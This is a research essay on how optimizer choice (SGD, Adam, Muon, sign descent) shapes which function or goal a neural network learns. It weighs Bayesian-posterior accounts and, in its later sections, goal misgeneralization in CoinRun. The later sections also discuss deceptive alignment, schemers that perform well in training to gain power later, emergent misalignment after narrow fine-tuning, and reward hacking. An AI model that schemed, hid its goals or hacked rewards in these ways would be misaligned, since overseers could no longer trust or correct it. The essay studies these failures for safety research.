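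After one step of Adam, the rotated copies' outputs on validation inputs differed more than 10,000 times as much as those of two copies whose weights differed only by a tiny random change. By the end of training, the products of the rotated copies' query and key matrices differed by 56%. With SGD or scalar-Adam, the rotated copies stayed almost identical.

The copies' outputs also differed, so later layers had not fully compensated for the different query-key products. Singh measured the distance between the copies' output scores on a scale where identical scores are 0 apart and unrelated scores of the same size are about 1.4 apart. The rotated copies trained with Adam ended 0.69 to 0.80 apart, while copies that differed by a tiny random change ended no more than 0.001 apart. The rotated copies' test accuracies, both around 40%, were within 0.23 percentage points of each other. Adam had turned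 one starting function into two different functions, and no one could have predicted this difference from the starting function alone. The distance between scores doesn't show how often the copies would have chosen different answers.

Singh also measured the effective rank of the change that training made to the query-key products. After 1,500 steps, it was 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam, 17.1 for Adam and 17.8 for Muon. When Singh compared the networks at the same training loss, it was 14.3 for Muon and 17.3 for Adam. Muon's apparent tendency to produce higher-rank changes therefore came mostly from comparing the networks at different stages of training.

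When trained with Muon, rotated copies ended with outputs 0.85 apart and copies with tiny random changes ended 0.87 apart, so the rotation itself had no visible effect. Muon amplified small numerical errors until the functions were very different. In a six-layer model trained on text, scalar-Adam's copies ended 0.44 apart whether Singh rotated the hidden coordinates or only made a tiny random change. Adam's rotated copies ended 0.36 to 0.37 apart. Adam's dependence on the coordinates was still visible after the first step in these larger models, but by the end of training, rounding errors can change a large network's function about as much as a hidden rotation does.

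## Whether a prior and a likelihood can describe these differences

In Bayesian terms, the architecture view explains which function a network learns by the function prior and a likelihood that is one for functions that fit every training example and zero for all others. Neither depends on the optimizer, so if they fully determine how often a network learns each function, SGD, Adam and Muon should all produce any given function equally often.

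The claim that training resembles Bayesian sampling can have three strengths:

- Exact match: the optimizer distribution equals the Bayesian posterior.
- Order-of-magnitude match: for the functions that either method commonly finds, the two probabilities agree to within about a factor of ten.
- Shared set: the optimizer and the posterior favour the same tiny fraction of all possible functions, but not necessarily in the same proportions.

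Mingard and colleagues argue for an order-of-magnitude match on most of their tasks, and they describe the remaining differences as real and sensitive to the choice of optimizer. Evidence against an exact match therefore doesn't refute their position, but it shows what their description leaves out.

### Two different optimizers can't both match exactly

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of functions. For distributions P and Q, it equals

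d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(f) − Q(f)|

Suppose two functions fit the data, and optimizer A reaches the first in 70% of runs while optimizer B reaches it in 30%. The distance between the two optimizers' distributions is then 0.4. A posterior that gives the first function a probability of 50% is 0.2 away from both distributions, and any other probability would put it further from at least one of them. In general, if two optimizer distributions are a distance d apart, at least one is d/2 or more from the posterior. This follows from the triangle inequality, so it holds for any network and dataset.

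The four adaptive optimizers that Mingard and colleagues compared had different average errors, from about 1% to 2.6%, so at most one of them could have matched the posterior exactly. The averages for RMSprop and Adagrad differed by 1.61 errors per 100 images. If no network made more than ten errors per 100 images, the total variation distance between these two optimizers' distributions was at least 0.16, and at least one of them was 0.08 or more from the posterior. These results apply only to the settings used, because changing Adam's batch size also changed its distribution.

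### A model in which gradient descent samples the posterior

Gradient descent can match the posterior exactly in a linear model. The earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent reaches (1, 2) and sign descent reaches (5/3, 5/3), and these solutions give the new input (3, −2) opposite labels. Suppose instead that each run starts from weights drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

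The weights that fit the example lie on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Restricting the prior to this line gives a Gaussian distribution along it, centred on (1, 2) with a standard deviation of 1. Gradient descent moves the weights at right angles to the line, so it doesn't change their position along it. Their initial position along the line already has this Gaussian distribution, so the final weights are exact samples from the posterior.

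Sign descent instead moves the weights diagonally, which shifts their position along the line. If z is a standard Gaussian random number, the output on (3, −2) is distributed as follows:

| Method | Output on (3, −2) | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | −1 + 3.58z | 39% |
| Gradient descent | −1 + 3.58z | 39% |
| Sign descent | 1.67 + 3.77z | 67% |

All three rows use the same model, data and initial distribution, so there is only one posterior. It matches gradient descent exactly here but is off by 28 percentage points for sign descent. It is also wrong about Adam with a negligible ε.

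Matthews, Hron and colleagues studied the general case in the workshop paper *Sample-then-optimize posterior sampling for Bayesian linear models* (2017). The sample-then-optimize method draws a model from the prior and then trains it to fit the data. According to Mingard and colleagues, this gives exact posterior samples in linear regression when gradient descent starts from Gaussian initial weights. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) traces the method to Papandreou and Yuille (2010).

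When the targets are noisy, the training procedure has to add separate random noise to them in each run and include a penalty in the loss for moving away from the initial weights. Otherwise, every run would fit the recorded targets exactly, even though a Bayesian would allow that they may be slightly wrong.

### Wide networks are not quite linear models

Mingard and colleagues support their view with an argument that fails when gradient descent trains all the layers in the usual way, as He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) explain in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*. The argument is that gradient descent should sample a very wide network's posterior too, because such a network, trained with small steps, behaves almost like a linear model in its weights.

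The problem is that two different measures of similarity between inputs are involved. One is the covariance K(a, b) between the outputs that random initial networks give on inputs a and b. The other is the neural tangent kernel Θ(a, b), which measures how much a training step on a changes the output on b. Suppose a is the only training input, its target is y, and the network initially computes f₀. The trained network's output on b is then

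f₀(b) + [Θ(b, a)/Θ(a, a)] (y − f₀(a))

A posterior sample has the same form with K in place of Θ. Suppose K(b, a)/K(a, a) is 0.5 and Θ(b, a)/Θ(a, a) is 0.8. If the output on a must rise by 1, training raises the output on b by 0.8, while Bayesian updating raises it by 0.5.

The distributions match for every dataset only if K and Θ are multiples of each other, which they generally aren't in a network with several trained layers. He and colleagues credit this observation to Lee and colleagues, and *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) repeats the conclusion for infinitely many networks of infinite width. So even gradient descent without adaptive step sizes or batch noise doesn't match the posterior exactly.

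Training only the final layer does sample the posterior, because that layer's contribution to Θ is exactly K. But the earlier layers then stay random, which removes much of the reason for using a deep network. He and colleagues instead train every layer, after adding a fixed random function to each network so that its initial outputs have covariance Θ. The trained networks then sample a posterior, but its prior also has covariance Θ instead of the original K.

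The same algebra covers any optimizer with a fixed preconditioner P. If J lists how each output changes with each weight, gradient descent has Θ = JJᵀ, and preconditioning changes it to JPJᵀ. K stays the same because it depends only on the initial weights. Two preconditioners whose kernels aren't multiples of each other therefore can't both match the posterior on every dataset. Training only the final layer is an extreme example, where P is zero for all earlier weights.

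### Changing the axes Adam uses

The rotation argument applies the same idea to one optimizer in different coordinates. Suppose an engineer draws the initial weights as usual but has the optimizer calculate its steps along rotated axes. The network and its initial weights haven't changed, so the prior, likelihood and posterior stay the same. SGD also follows the same path, but Adam can follow a different one. If this changes how often Adam learns each function, those frequencies can't match the posterior for both sets of axes.

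In the one-point example, if one axis points along (1, 2), sign descent moves in the same direction as gradient descent. It then labels (3, −2) positive 39% of the time, which matches the posterior exactly, compared with 67% for the original axes. This calculation is for a two-weight model, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in a real network.

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, made this change in real networks. At each step, they rotated the gradient, passed it to Adam, and rotated the update back before applying it. Rotating all the weights together slowed the training of a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights by 16% and that of a small vision transformer by 96%. It slowed the training of a ResNet-50 image network very little.

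These results show that Adam's usual axes matter for how fast transformers train. They don't show whether the rotated and unrotated versions would learn different functions at the same training loss, which a comparison with the posterior requires. The best evidence on that point in networks comes from DePavia and colleagues, who found that a rotation changed the decision boundary learned with Adam from bent to straight. The clusters in their data overlapped, so the posterior would need a likelihood that tolerates errors.

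In Singh's experiment, rotated copies of a transformer started as the same function, and Adam trained them into two different functions. This shows that the initial function doesn't determine the final one, but the average over random starts could still match the posterior. If the initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, the rotated starting point is exactly as likely as the original, so rotating every starting point leaves Adam's distribution over functions unchanged. A rotation can change that distribution only if, like the one in the one-point example, it does more than relabel equivalent hidden coordinates.

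### Putting the optimizer into the prior

A defender of the Bayesian description could reply that the prior should include the optimizer's bias toward certain functions. The subtitle of *Same Error, Different Function* calls the optimizer "an implicit prior". If a network trained with Adam tends to learn certain functions, one could give those functions more prior probability and keep the rest of the theory.

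This works in a linear model when the preconditioner is fixed. Preconditioned gradient descent, θ ← θ − ηPg, always moves in the direction Px when there is a single training input x. From initial weights w₀, it therefore reaches

w = w₀ + Px (y − xᵀw₀)/(xᵀPx)

If w₀ comes from a Gaussian distribution with covariance P, this is also the formula for a posterior sample. This is because a fixed preconditioner only changes the units in which the weights are measured. In the new units, the method is ordinary gradient descent from standard Gaussian weights, which already samples the posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives the formula for many examples and noisy targets.

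The distribution of the initial weights has to change as well. If an engineer switches to a preconditioner P but still draws the initial weights with equal variances, the formula for w holds, although w is generally no longer a posterior sample. Engineers rarely change the initial distribution when they switch from SGD to Adam.

A larger problem for sign descent is that no single preconditioner P describes it. With the training input (1, 2), sign descent moves both weights equally, which requires P = diag(1, 1/2). If the initial weights also have this covariance, sign descent samples the corresponding posterior exactly, and sign descent and the posterior both label (3, −2) positive about 70% of the time. But with the training input (2, 1), P must be diag(1/2, 1). The prior would therefore depend on the training data, although a prior is supposed to describe beliefs held before seeing the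 data.

No prior, even a more complicated one, works for every training example when sign descent starts from standard Gaussian weights. When both entries of the input are positive, sign descent changes both weights equally, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial distribution. A prior can reproduce this for all such inputs and all targets only if its density is bell-shaped in w₁ − w₂ and flat in w₁ + w₂. When the entries have opposite signs, sign descent moves the weights in opposite directions, so the density would have to be flat in w₁ − w₂ and bell-shaped in w₁ + w₂, which contradicts the first requirement.

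For a single training set, though, one can always use the optimizer's own distribution over functions that fit the data as the prior. All of those functions have a likelihood of one, so the posterior is the same distribution. This description is correct but uninformative, because it would work equally well for any optimizer. An implicit prior is informative only if researchers can estimate it from some training sets and use it to predict what the optimizer will learn from others. *Same Error, Different Function* studies one set of stock-market data, so its experiments support "implicit prior" as a loose name for the optimizer's influence but don't test whether a fixed prior holds across training sets.

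An approximate version may still be useful for Adam. Some layers might have larger gradients than others on almost every dataset. Much of Adam's scaling would then depend on the architecture, and a fixed P could capture that part. Results from Maes and colleagues are consistent with this. When they rotated only among the weights feeding into the same unit, Adam trained as well as before, and GPT-2 improved slightly. This suggests that differences in step size within a unit do little for training speed, so the useful differences may be between units or layers. Experiments still need to test whether those differences are stable enough across datasets to act as a prior, and whether they also determine which function Adam learns.

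### Whether the noise in SGD makes it Bayesian

The calculations so far used optimizers without noise, so all the randomness came from the initial weights. In other theories, SGD resembles Bayesian sampling because its small batches add noise.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start with the Bayesian evidence for a model, which is the probability it gives to the training labels after averaging over its prior. Near a minimum of the loss, the evidence is approximately

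e^(−C) × √(λ/λ₁) × √(λ/λ₂) × …

Here C is the loss at the minimum, including a penalty on large weights, λ is the strength of the penalty, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the curvatures in different directions. If two minima have the same loss but one has a hundredth of the other's curvature in one direction, the flatter one contributes ten times as much evidence because it occupies more of weight space. This is a local version of the volume argument.

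Smith and Le propose that batch noise drives SGD out of narrow minima and towards broad ones with more evidence. For a learning rate η, N training examples and a batch size B, they calculate the scale of the noise as

g = η(N/B − 1) ≈ ηN/B

Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size therefore has about the same effect on the noise. They tested this by training a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 MNIST images. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over a hundredfold range. These results support their formula for the noise, but they don't show that SGD samples the posterior.

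Mingard and colleagues' results with Adam partly fit the formula. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 increased the average error from 2.20% to 2.67%, and then multiplying the learning rate by four reduced it to 2.14%. With both changes, the most common functions had almost the same probabilities as with the smaller batch. But across all the functions found, the match was closer when the learning rate stayed the same. The noise scale therefore predicted the average error better than it predicted the full distribution, although Smith and Le derived it for SGD, not Adam.

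To sample the posterior, noisy gradient descent needs a specific kind of noise. Let U be the negative logarithm of the posterior density, up to a constant, and let ξ be a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Langevin sampling uses the update

θ ← θ − η∇U(θ) + √(2η) ξ

With small enough steps and enough time, the weights visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. This requires noise that is equally strong in every direction and everywhere in weight space. Smith and Le acknowledge that SGD's noise meets neither condition, and Mingard and colleagues, citing Mandt and others, say that SGD doesn't converge exactly to the posterior.

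Batch noise also can't sample among solutions that fit the data perfectly. With squared error, each example's gradient is proportional to its error. At a solution that fits the data perfectly, every error is zero, so every batch gives a gradient of zero and SGD stops. In the one-point example, SGD stops when it first reaches the line of solutions, so its agreement with the posterior comes entirely from its random starting weights.

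### The correction an adaptive sampler needs

Langevin sampling can use a preconditioner and still sample the right posterior, but it has to change the noise as well as the gradient. For a single weight with a preconditioner p(θ), the update is

θ ← θ + η[−p(θ)U′(θ) + p′(θ)] + √(2ηp(θ)) ξ

The term p′(θ), the slope of the preconditioner, corrects for step sizes that vary with θ. Without it, a sampler spends too little time in regions where steps are large, so its final density is proportional to e^(−U)/p instead of e^(−U). If two regions are equally probable under the posterior, and p is mostly 1 in the first and mostly 4 in the second, the uncorrected sampler spends about 80% of its time in the first and 20% in the second.

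Adam lacks this correction, and its noise also has the wrong size. Suppose batch noise dominates the gradient, with a standard deviation of 1 for one weight and 10 for another. Adam divides by the typical size of each gradient, so its preconditioner is about 1 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Both weights then receive equally strong noise. A Langevin sampler would give the second weight a tenth of the noise variance of the first, to match its smaller preconditioner. Under Adam, the second weight therefore varies, relative to the first, as if its posterior variance were ten times as large, so its spread is about three times as wide. This estimate leaves out momentum and assumes the running averages have settled.

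If p is constant, p′ is zero, and a preconditioned Langevin sampler needs only the right amount of noise for its final distribution not to depend on p. With that noise and endless training, the preconditioner would affect only speed, and the architecture view would be exactly right. Without noise, the preconditioner helps determine where training stops, as the one-point example shows. Ordinary training is closer to the noise-free case once the network fits its data, so Langevin sampling can't justify claiming an exact match.

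### How much room a factor of ten leaves

Optimizers can differ greatly even when their probabilities match the posterior to within an order of magnitude. Suppose only two functions fit the data, with posterior probabilities of 10/11 and 1/11, or about 91% and 9%. An optimizer that reverses these probabilities stays within a factor of ten for both functions, yet it usually learns the one with the lower posterior probability. The total variation distance between the optimizer's distribution and the posterior is then 9/11, or about 0.82, the maximum possible within a factor of ten. Even if all the probabilities agree to within a factor of two, the distance can be as large as 1/3.

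Both views can therefore describe the same experiment correctly. In the main MNIST experiment, 100 test images allow about 10³⁰ functions. On a logarithmic plot covering 30 orders of magnitude, a factor of two takes up 1% of the axis. Suppose the posterior gives two leading functions 50% and 25%, while an optimizer gives them 25% and 50%. Both points would lie very close to the line of perfect agreement, but the most common function would be different. The same factor of two would not matter in practice for a function with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, because no one would see that function either way.

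The optimizer's influence is therefore small compared with the range of the prior, but it can be large among the few functions that training finds. If one leading function identifies birds by shape and the other by background, an engineer would care which one the optimizer makes more likely.

The claim that the optimizer and the posterior favour the same tiny set of functions leaves even more room for the optimizer to affect which function the network learns. Picking out one function among 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits of information, or yes/no choices. Mingard and colleagues found 913 functions in both their SGD runs and their posterior samples, and choosing one of these takes about 10 bits. By this count, the data and the prior could supply the other 90 bits, and the optimizer and the random start could determine which of the 913 functions is learned.

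However, most of those 90 bits reflect accuracy. Only about 167,000 labellings of 100 images have three or fewer errors, and choosing among them takes about 17 bits. Any classifier that reliably makes so few errors therefore accounts for about 83 of the 100 bits, whatever algorithm produced it. The small size of this set is relevant to why networks generalise at all, which is the main question Mingard and colleagues ask. But two very different methods could both favour the set simply because both are accurate, so this shared preference is weak evidence that the optimizer has no bias of its own.

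The order-of-magnitude match is a stronger claim, and it does not always hold. The two distributions matched poorly when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. Finite samples could explain some of that mismatch, but SGD's average error was also more than twice the posterior's. A prior and a likelihood therefore describe trained networks well on some datasets and poorly on others, even with the same kind of network.

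### What 100 ordinary images can show

Mingard and colleagues define a function by its labels on the test set. They call this a coarse-graining because each such function stands for many functions on the space of all possible images. Grouping functions this way can hide differences between two distributions but can't create them, so the distance measured on 100 images is a lower bound on the distance over all inputs.

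In the one-point example, suppose the only test input is (1, 1), which is close to the training input. Gradient descent and sign descent both give it a positive label in virtually every run, so the test shows almost no difference between them. The 28-point difference appears only on an input such as (3, −2), which points in a very different direction from the training input.

The same can happen with photographs. Suppose one network recognises birds by shape and another by background, and only one ordinary photograph in a thousand has a misleading background. A random test set of 100 photographs contains no misleading ones about 90% of the time. If the networks agree on all other photographs, they count as the same function on a test set without misleading ones. Two optimizers could then have identical measured distributions over functions even if one always produced the first network and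 the other always produced the second.

Adding more ordinary images quickly becomes impractical. Mingard and colleagues explain that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of trained networks needed for a similar comparison, so an experiment with a million networks would require a trillion. They suggest estimating the probabilities on larger sets by assuming that errors on different images are independent. That assumption would be least reliable for images with misleading backgrounds, because a network that relies on the background would tend to get them all wrong.

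Replacing some of the ordinary images with ones that the likely functions label differently would take less compute. The Gaussian-process calculation can give the posterior for any set of images, so researchers could compare it with SGD, Adam and Muon on images of birds with misleading backgrounds. The main difficulty is that networks would probably make more varied errors on such images, so each function would appear less often. Mingard and colleagues note that tasks with higher error rates are harder to sample, and that the optimizer's bias may be larger on them.

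## Whether optimizer choice could change the goal a network learns

Like an image classifier, a network that chooses actions can rely on the wrong feature, and it may act on that feature skilfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from incompetence. A robot that walks smoothly to the wrong room in an unfamiliar building has kept its capabilities but is pursuing the wrong goal, whereas one that falls over has lost a capability.

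A learned goal here means whatever a system competently pursues when conditions differ from training, regardless of what the network represents internally. Langosco and colleagues made this precise by asking whether a path through a small grid was better explained by the system heading for some square or by it following a fixed set of reactions with no goal. They scored each explanation by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so lower was better. When they moved the target and a policy still walked to its old location, the goal explanation scored 14.1 and the no-goal explanation 30. When a policy got stuck after a change of starting point, the scores were 72 and 69 respectively. This calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, where researchers have to design tests that distinguish between the likely goals.

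The argument that an optimizer could change a learned goal rests on four claims:

1. Training can reward several goals equally.
2. Networks that pursue those goals compute functions that differ only in conditions absent from training.
3. Optimizers differ in which of those functions they tend to reach.
4. This difference carries over to goal-directed behaviour in large models.

### The agent that ran past the coin

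The clearest evidence that training can leave a goal undetermined comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it using reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so aiming for the coin and aiming to go right earned the same reward.

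The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened consistently across random seeds. A policy is a function from observations to actions, so a policy of going right and a policy of seeking the coin could produce the same actions on every training level but different actions on the new ones.

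Better data can reduce the ambiguity. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often. But designers can only add such levels if they have thought of the unintended goal, and a few may not be enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach cheese in the top right corner, then scattered the cheese over progressively larger regions around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

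Another objection is that an agent may not have a single goal. Agents trained with the coin always at the end still missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence on them. The training method also used two outputs, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it in all 114 trials in which it got there. Apparently the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall. An experiment should therefore record how often an agent acts on each possible goal, instead of assigning it just one.

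### How two optimizers could learn two goals

A one-step version of CoinRun shows how the optimizer could determine which goal the agent learns. The agent steps left or right and earns a reward of 1 for stepping towards the coin. Right is +1 and left is −1. Three faint inputs each equal 0.5 times the direction of the coin, and one strong input equals the direction of the end wall. The agent multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get z, and steps right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In training, the coin and the wall are always on the same side.

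All four weights start at zero. The gradient of the expected reward always points along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1), so gradient descent on the negative reward moves the weights in that direction. Sign descent moves them along (1, 1, 1, 1). Both agents approach a perfect training reward. In a test with the coin on the left and the wall on the right, z is proportional to

Gradient descent: −0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 1 = 0.25
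Sign descent: −0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = −0.5

The agent trained with gradient descent tends to go to the wall, while the one trained with sign descent tends to go to the coin. The results would be reversed if the wall had the three faint inputs and the coin had the strong one. "Goal" may be too strong a word for behavior that lasts a single step, but the example shows that reward alone can't prevent the choice of optimizer from affecting what an agent learns.

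This example also shows why consistency across seeds is weak evidence about optimizers. If the weights started at small random values instead of zero, long training would still send nearly every gradient-descent agent to the wall and nearly every sign-descent agent to the coin. A researcher who used only one optimizer would see the same goal nearly every time and might conclude that the data and architecture had determined it. Langosco and colleagues trained all their video-game agents with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO. PPO determines which gradient to follow, and an optimizer such as Adam then turns that gradient into a step. Consistency across their seeds therefore can't show whether a different optimizer would have produced coin-seeking agents.

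The best evidence that the optimizer affects which of such functions a real network learns comes from classifiers trained on data with more than one predictive feature. In the digit-and-pixel experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, for example, networks trained with SGD relied on different features from networks trained with Muon on the same images. Results on standard benchmarks were less consistent, and which optimizer did better sometimes depended on the tuning.

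The main objection to extending these results to goals comes from the architecture view. In the one-step game, about 55% of random weights that fit the training levels make the network go to the wall in the test, and 45% make it go to the coin. The prior hardly favours either goal, so the optimizer can determine which one the network learns. If one goal accounted for 99.99% of the weights that fit, networks trained with most optimizers might learn it. Langosco and colleagues make a similar prediction, citing Valle Pérez and colleagues, that agents will learn goals based on simple features. Going right may account for a much larger share of the weights that fit than going to the coin, because it doesn't require the network to recognise a coin. Nobody has measured how much larger.

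### What alignment researchers say about the optimizer

Researchers who worry about AI systems learning unintended goals have written a good deal about training's inductive biases, but much less about the choice between SGD, Adam and Muon. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), an influential early account, examines mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search for actions that score well on some objective. The paper calls whatever produces the network the "base optimizer", and defines it as "the machine learning algorithm and model architecture". The term therefore combines the learning algorithm with the architecture, whose influences this debate tries to separate.

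Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues attribute simplicity bias to explicit penalties and to the architecture. They also discuss reachability, the idea that training may never find a good solution if the solutions around it perform badly. Pascanu and colleagues similarly argue that training can reach only some of the functions a network can represent. But Hubinger and colleagues apply reachability to local search in general, which includes both gradient descent and genetic algorithms, and do not compare one gradient method with another.

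Their simple model of when a network will learn to search treats the optimizer in the same general way. Suppose the environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training supplies P bits of optimization, and giving the network the ability to do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of them. The total optimization applied to each situation is then

(P − f(x))/N + x

If f(x) = 2x, learning to search is worthwhile once N is greater than 2, because the network can reuse the same ability in every situation. The optimizer affects this model only through P, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Two optimizers with the same P would therefore be identical in the model, even if they led to different objectives.

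In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) considers a case in which no amount of ordinary training data would determine which goal a model learns. A deceptively aligned model performs well in training because good performance helps it pursue some other goal later. It behaves the same during training as a model with the intended goal, so inductive biases determine which of the two models results. This is a stronger version of the claim that training can reward several goals equally, though it applies only to models that understand they are in training.

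Hubinger analyses training under both low and high path dependence. Low path dependence means that similar training runs all arrive at essentially the same simple solution, and he cites work by Mingard and colleagues as evidence for it. High path dependence means that the order in which a model learns things affects the solution it reaches. He thinks both are possible but leans slightly towards low.

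Under high path dependence, the optimizer could matter because it can change the order of learning. In Hubinger's account, a model that acquires an accurate version of the intended goal before it understands the training process gains nothing by becoming deceptive. He thinks this order is unlikely for complex goals. Gradient descent learns the components of a linear network one at a time, while simplified Muon learns them all at once. If goals and knowledge about training behaved like these components, changing the optimizer could change which the model learned first. This is speculative because no experiment connects the linear-network result to how models learn goals.

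Hubinger and Hebbar (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. They ask how much two laboratories' models would differ if both laboratories used broadly the same approach but implemented it differently. If the models would differ a lot, a laboratory that wanted to reproduce another's well-behaved model would have to copy its training procedure closely. Switching from AdamW to Muon is a change of this kind, although they don't discuss it. They mostly take no position on how path-dependent training is.

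They also group sensitivity to random seeds with sensitivity to the training setup, and guess that the two are correlated. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks separately whether the result would change with different starting weights, whether it would change with slightly different settings, and whether it depends on training having to build the model in steps. The one-step game supports this separation, because the goal learned there depends on the optimizer but hardly on the starting weights.

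Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that standard training methods would turn a sufficiently advanced, goal-directed model into a "schemer", one that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power. He regards Mingard and colleagues' results as weak evidence that building a model in steps doesn't affect the final model, but guesses that the path does. He thinks scheming is more likely if the path matters, because training might arrive at a schemer's goal early and then get stuck with it. He uses "SGD" to mean the training process in general and doesn't ask whether Adam would take a different path.

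The match that Mingard and colleagues found doesn't rule out that the choice of optimizer affects the goal a network learns, because two optimizers could still differ in which function they favour most.

### Evidence from language models

The most direct evidence about large models concerns emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. *Evil Spectra* (2026) compares several sizes of Qwen3, a family of language models, across different optimizers, datasets and batch sizes. The optimizer had the largest effect of these choices. The rate of misaligned answers varied sevenfold between optimizers, while model size made a negligible difference.

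The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trained matrices to each chosen weight matrix. In a summary on the forum LessWrong of work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, Jason reports that optimizers which concentrated this update in fewer directions damaged alignment more. A penalty that pushed the update towards more equal singular values reduced the damage. According to a forum comment about the paper, Muon produced less emergent misalignment and SGD more, which fits this pattern because Muon evens out singular values.

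An update with one singular value of 5 has the same overall size as an update with 25 singular values of 1, because the squares add up to 25 in both cases. But the first changes a layer's output five times as much for an input along its one strong direction. If many unrelated questions activate that direction, a concentrated update could affect the answers to all of them. This is only a possible explanation, but the penalty experiment suggests that the shape of the update matters, not just which optimizer is used.

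This is good evidence that the optimizer can affect safety-relevant behaviour in language models, but weaker evidence that it can affect their goals. A learned goal, by definition, involves competent pursuit, and a model can give a hostile answer to a single question without competently pursuing anything. The comparison also needs models that have learned the narrow task equally well, because an optimizer that barely changed the model would leave its alignment mostly intact.

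*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) finds that switching to Muon for fine-tuning makes a model pretrained with Adam perform worse, apparently because the switch disrupts what the model learned in pretraining. The disruption grows with the strength of the updates, and LoRA narrows the gap between the two optimizers. So if models fine-tuned with different optimizers differ in misalignment, the cause might be a mismatch with the pretraining optimizer rather than a general bias of each optimizer. *Evil Spectra* uses LoRA, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

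A related line of work concerns reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained models on mathematical reasoning. In runs that led to reward hacking, the main directions of the weight updates changed much more than in clean runs. The researchers then restricted each gradient to a subspace taken from clean training. If P is the matrix that projects onto this subspace, the plain form of the rule is

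θ ← θ − ηPg

The restriction delayed reward hacking and better preserved performance on the task. Because the restriction changes the update rule, the result supports the idea that an optimizer can be designed to avoid certain behaviour. But P contains information about clean training, which Adam and Muon don't have. Reward hacking also differs from the CoinRun problem, because a shortcut can earn more reward than the intended solution, while the two goals in CoinRun earn the same reward.

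Deng and colleagues reduced bad behaviour by restricting which directions the updates used, while the penalty in *Evil Spectra* reduced it by making the updates use their directions more evenly. These results are compatible because the two methods controlled different properties of the updates, but they make it unlikely that using more directions, or fewer, generally improves alignment.

One forum commenter notes anecdotes that the Kimi models respond differently from Llama and Claude, and suggests that Muon might be part of the reason. Kimi K2's developers did pretrain it with MuonClip, a version of Muon. But the commenter also mentions the developers' effort in choosing the training data, and the models differ in architecture and fine-tuning too, so the anecdotes can't show how much of the difference, if any, comes from the optimizer.

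No published experiment appears to vary the optimizer and measure which goal a reinforcement-learning agent competently pursues after training, although *Evil Spectra* supports part of the claim about large models.

### An experiment that could test the link

CoinRun would be a good place to start, because researchers already know two of the goals an agent might learn there. They could train agents using SGD with momentum, Adam, sign descent and Muon, with the same architecture and sets of initial weights for each optimizer. They would also vary the share of training levels in which the coin is placed randomly, from 0% to 2%. An optimizer effect should be easiest to see where the two goals are most evenly matched, which is probably somewhere in that range.

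Keeping the data fixed is harder in reinforcement learning than in image classification because an agent collects its own experience. An optimizer that makes the agent move right early in training also changes what it sees later. The researchers could therefore run the experiment in two ways, one with each agent playing the game as usual and one with every network learning to imitate the same recorded games, all played on levels where the coin was at the end. If the optimizers produced different goals only when agents collected their own experience, the difference would depend on the agents' influence on their own training data.

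Each optimizer would need its own tuning. The CoinRun experiment could follow *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which pairs AdamW and Muon runs that start from matched weights and gives each optimizer a fixed pool of candidate settings. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons but was more sensitive to tuning. Choosing one setting at random worsened a validation measure by an average of 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW. The benchmark measures loss and training time, not behaviour. In the CoinRun experiment, the researchers should choose settings by reward on new ordinary levels and never by the goal tests, because using those tests would select for the goal they want to measure.

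The agents would also have to reach the same training reward before the comparison. The researchers could save each network regularly during training and compare the first saved versions to reach a chosen reward. They could then repeat the comparison at a higher reward to check whether the result depends on the stopping point.

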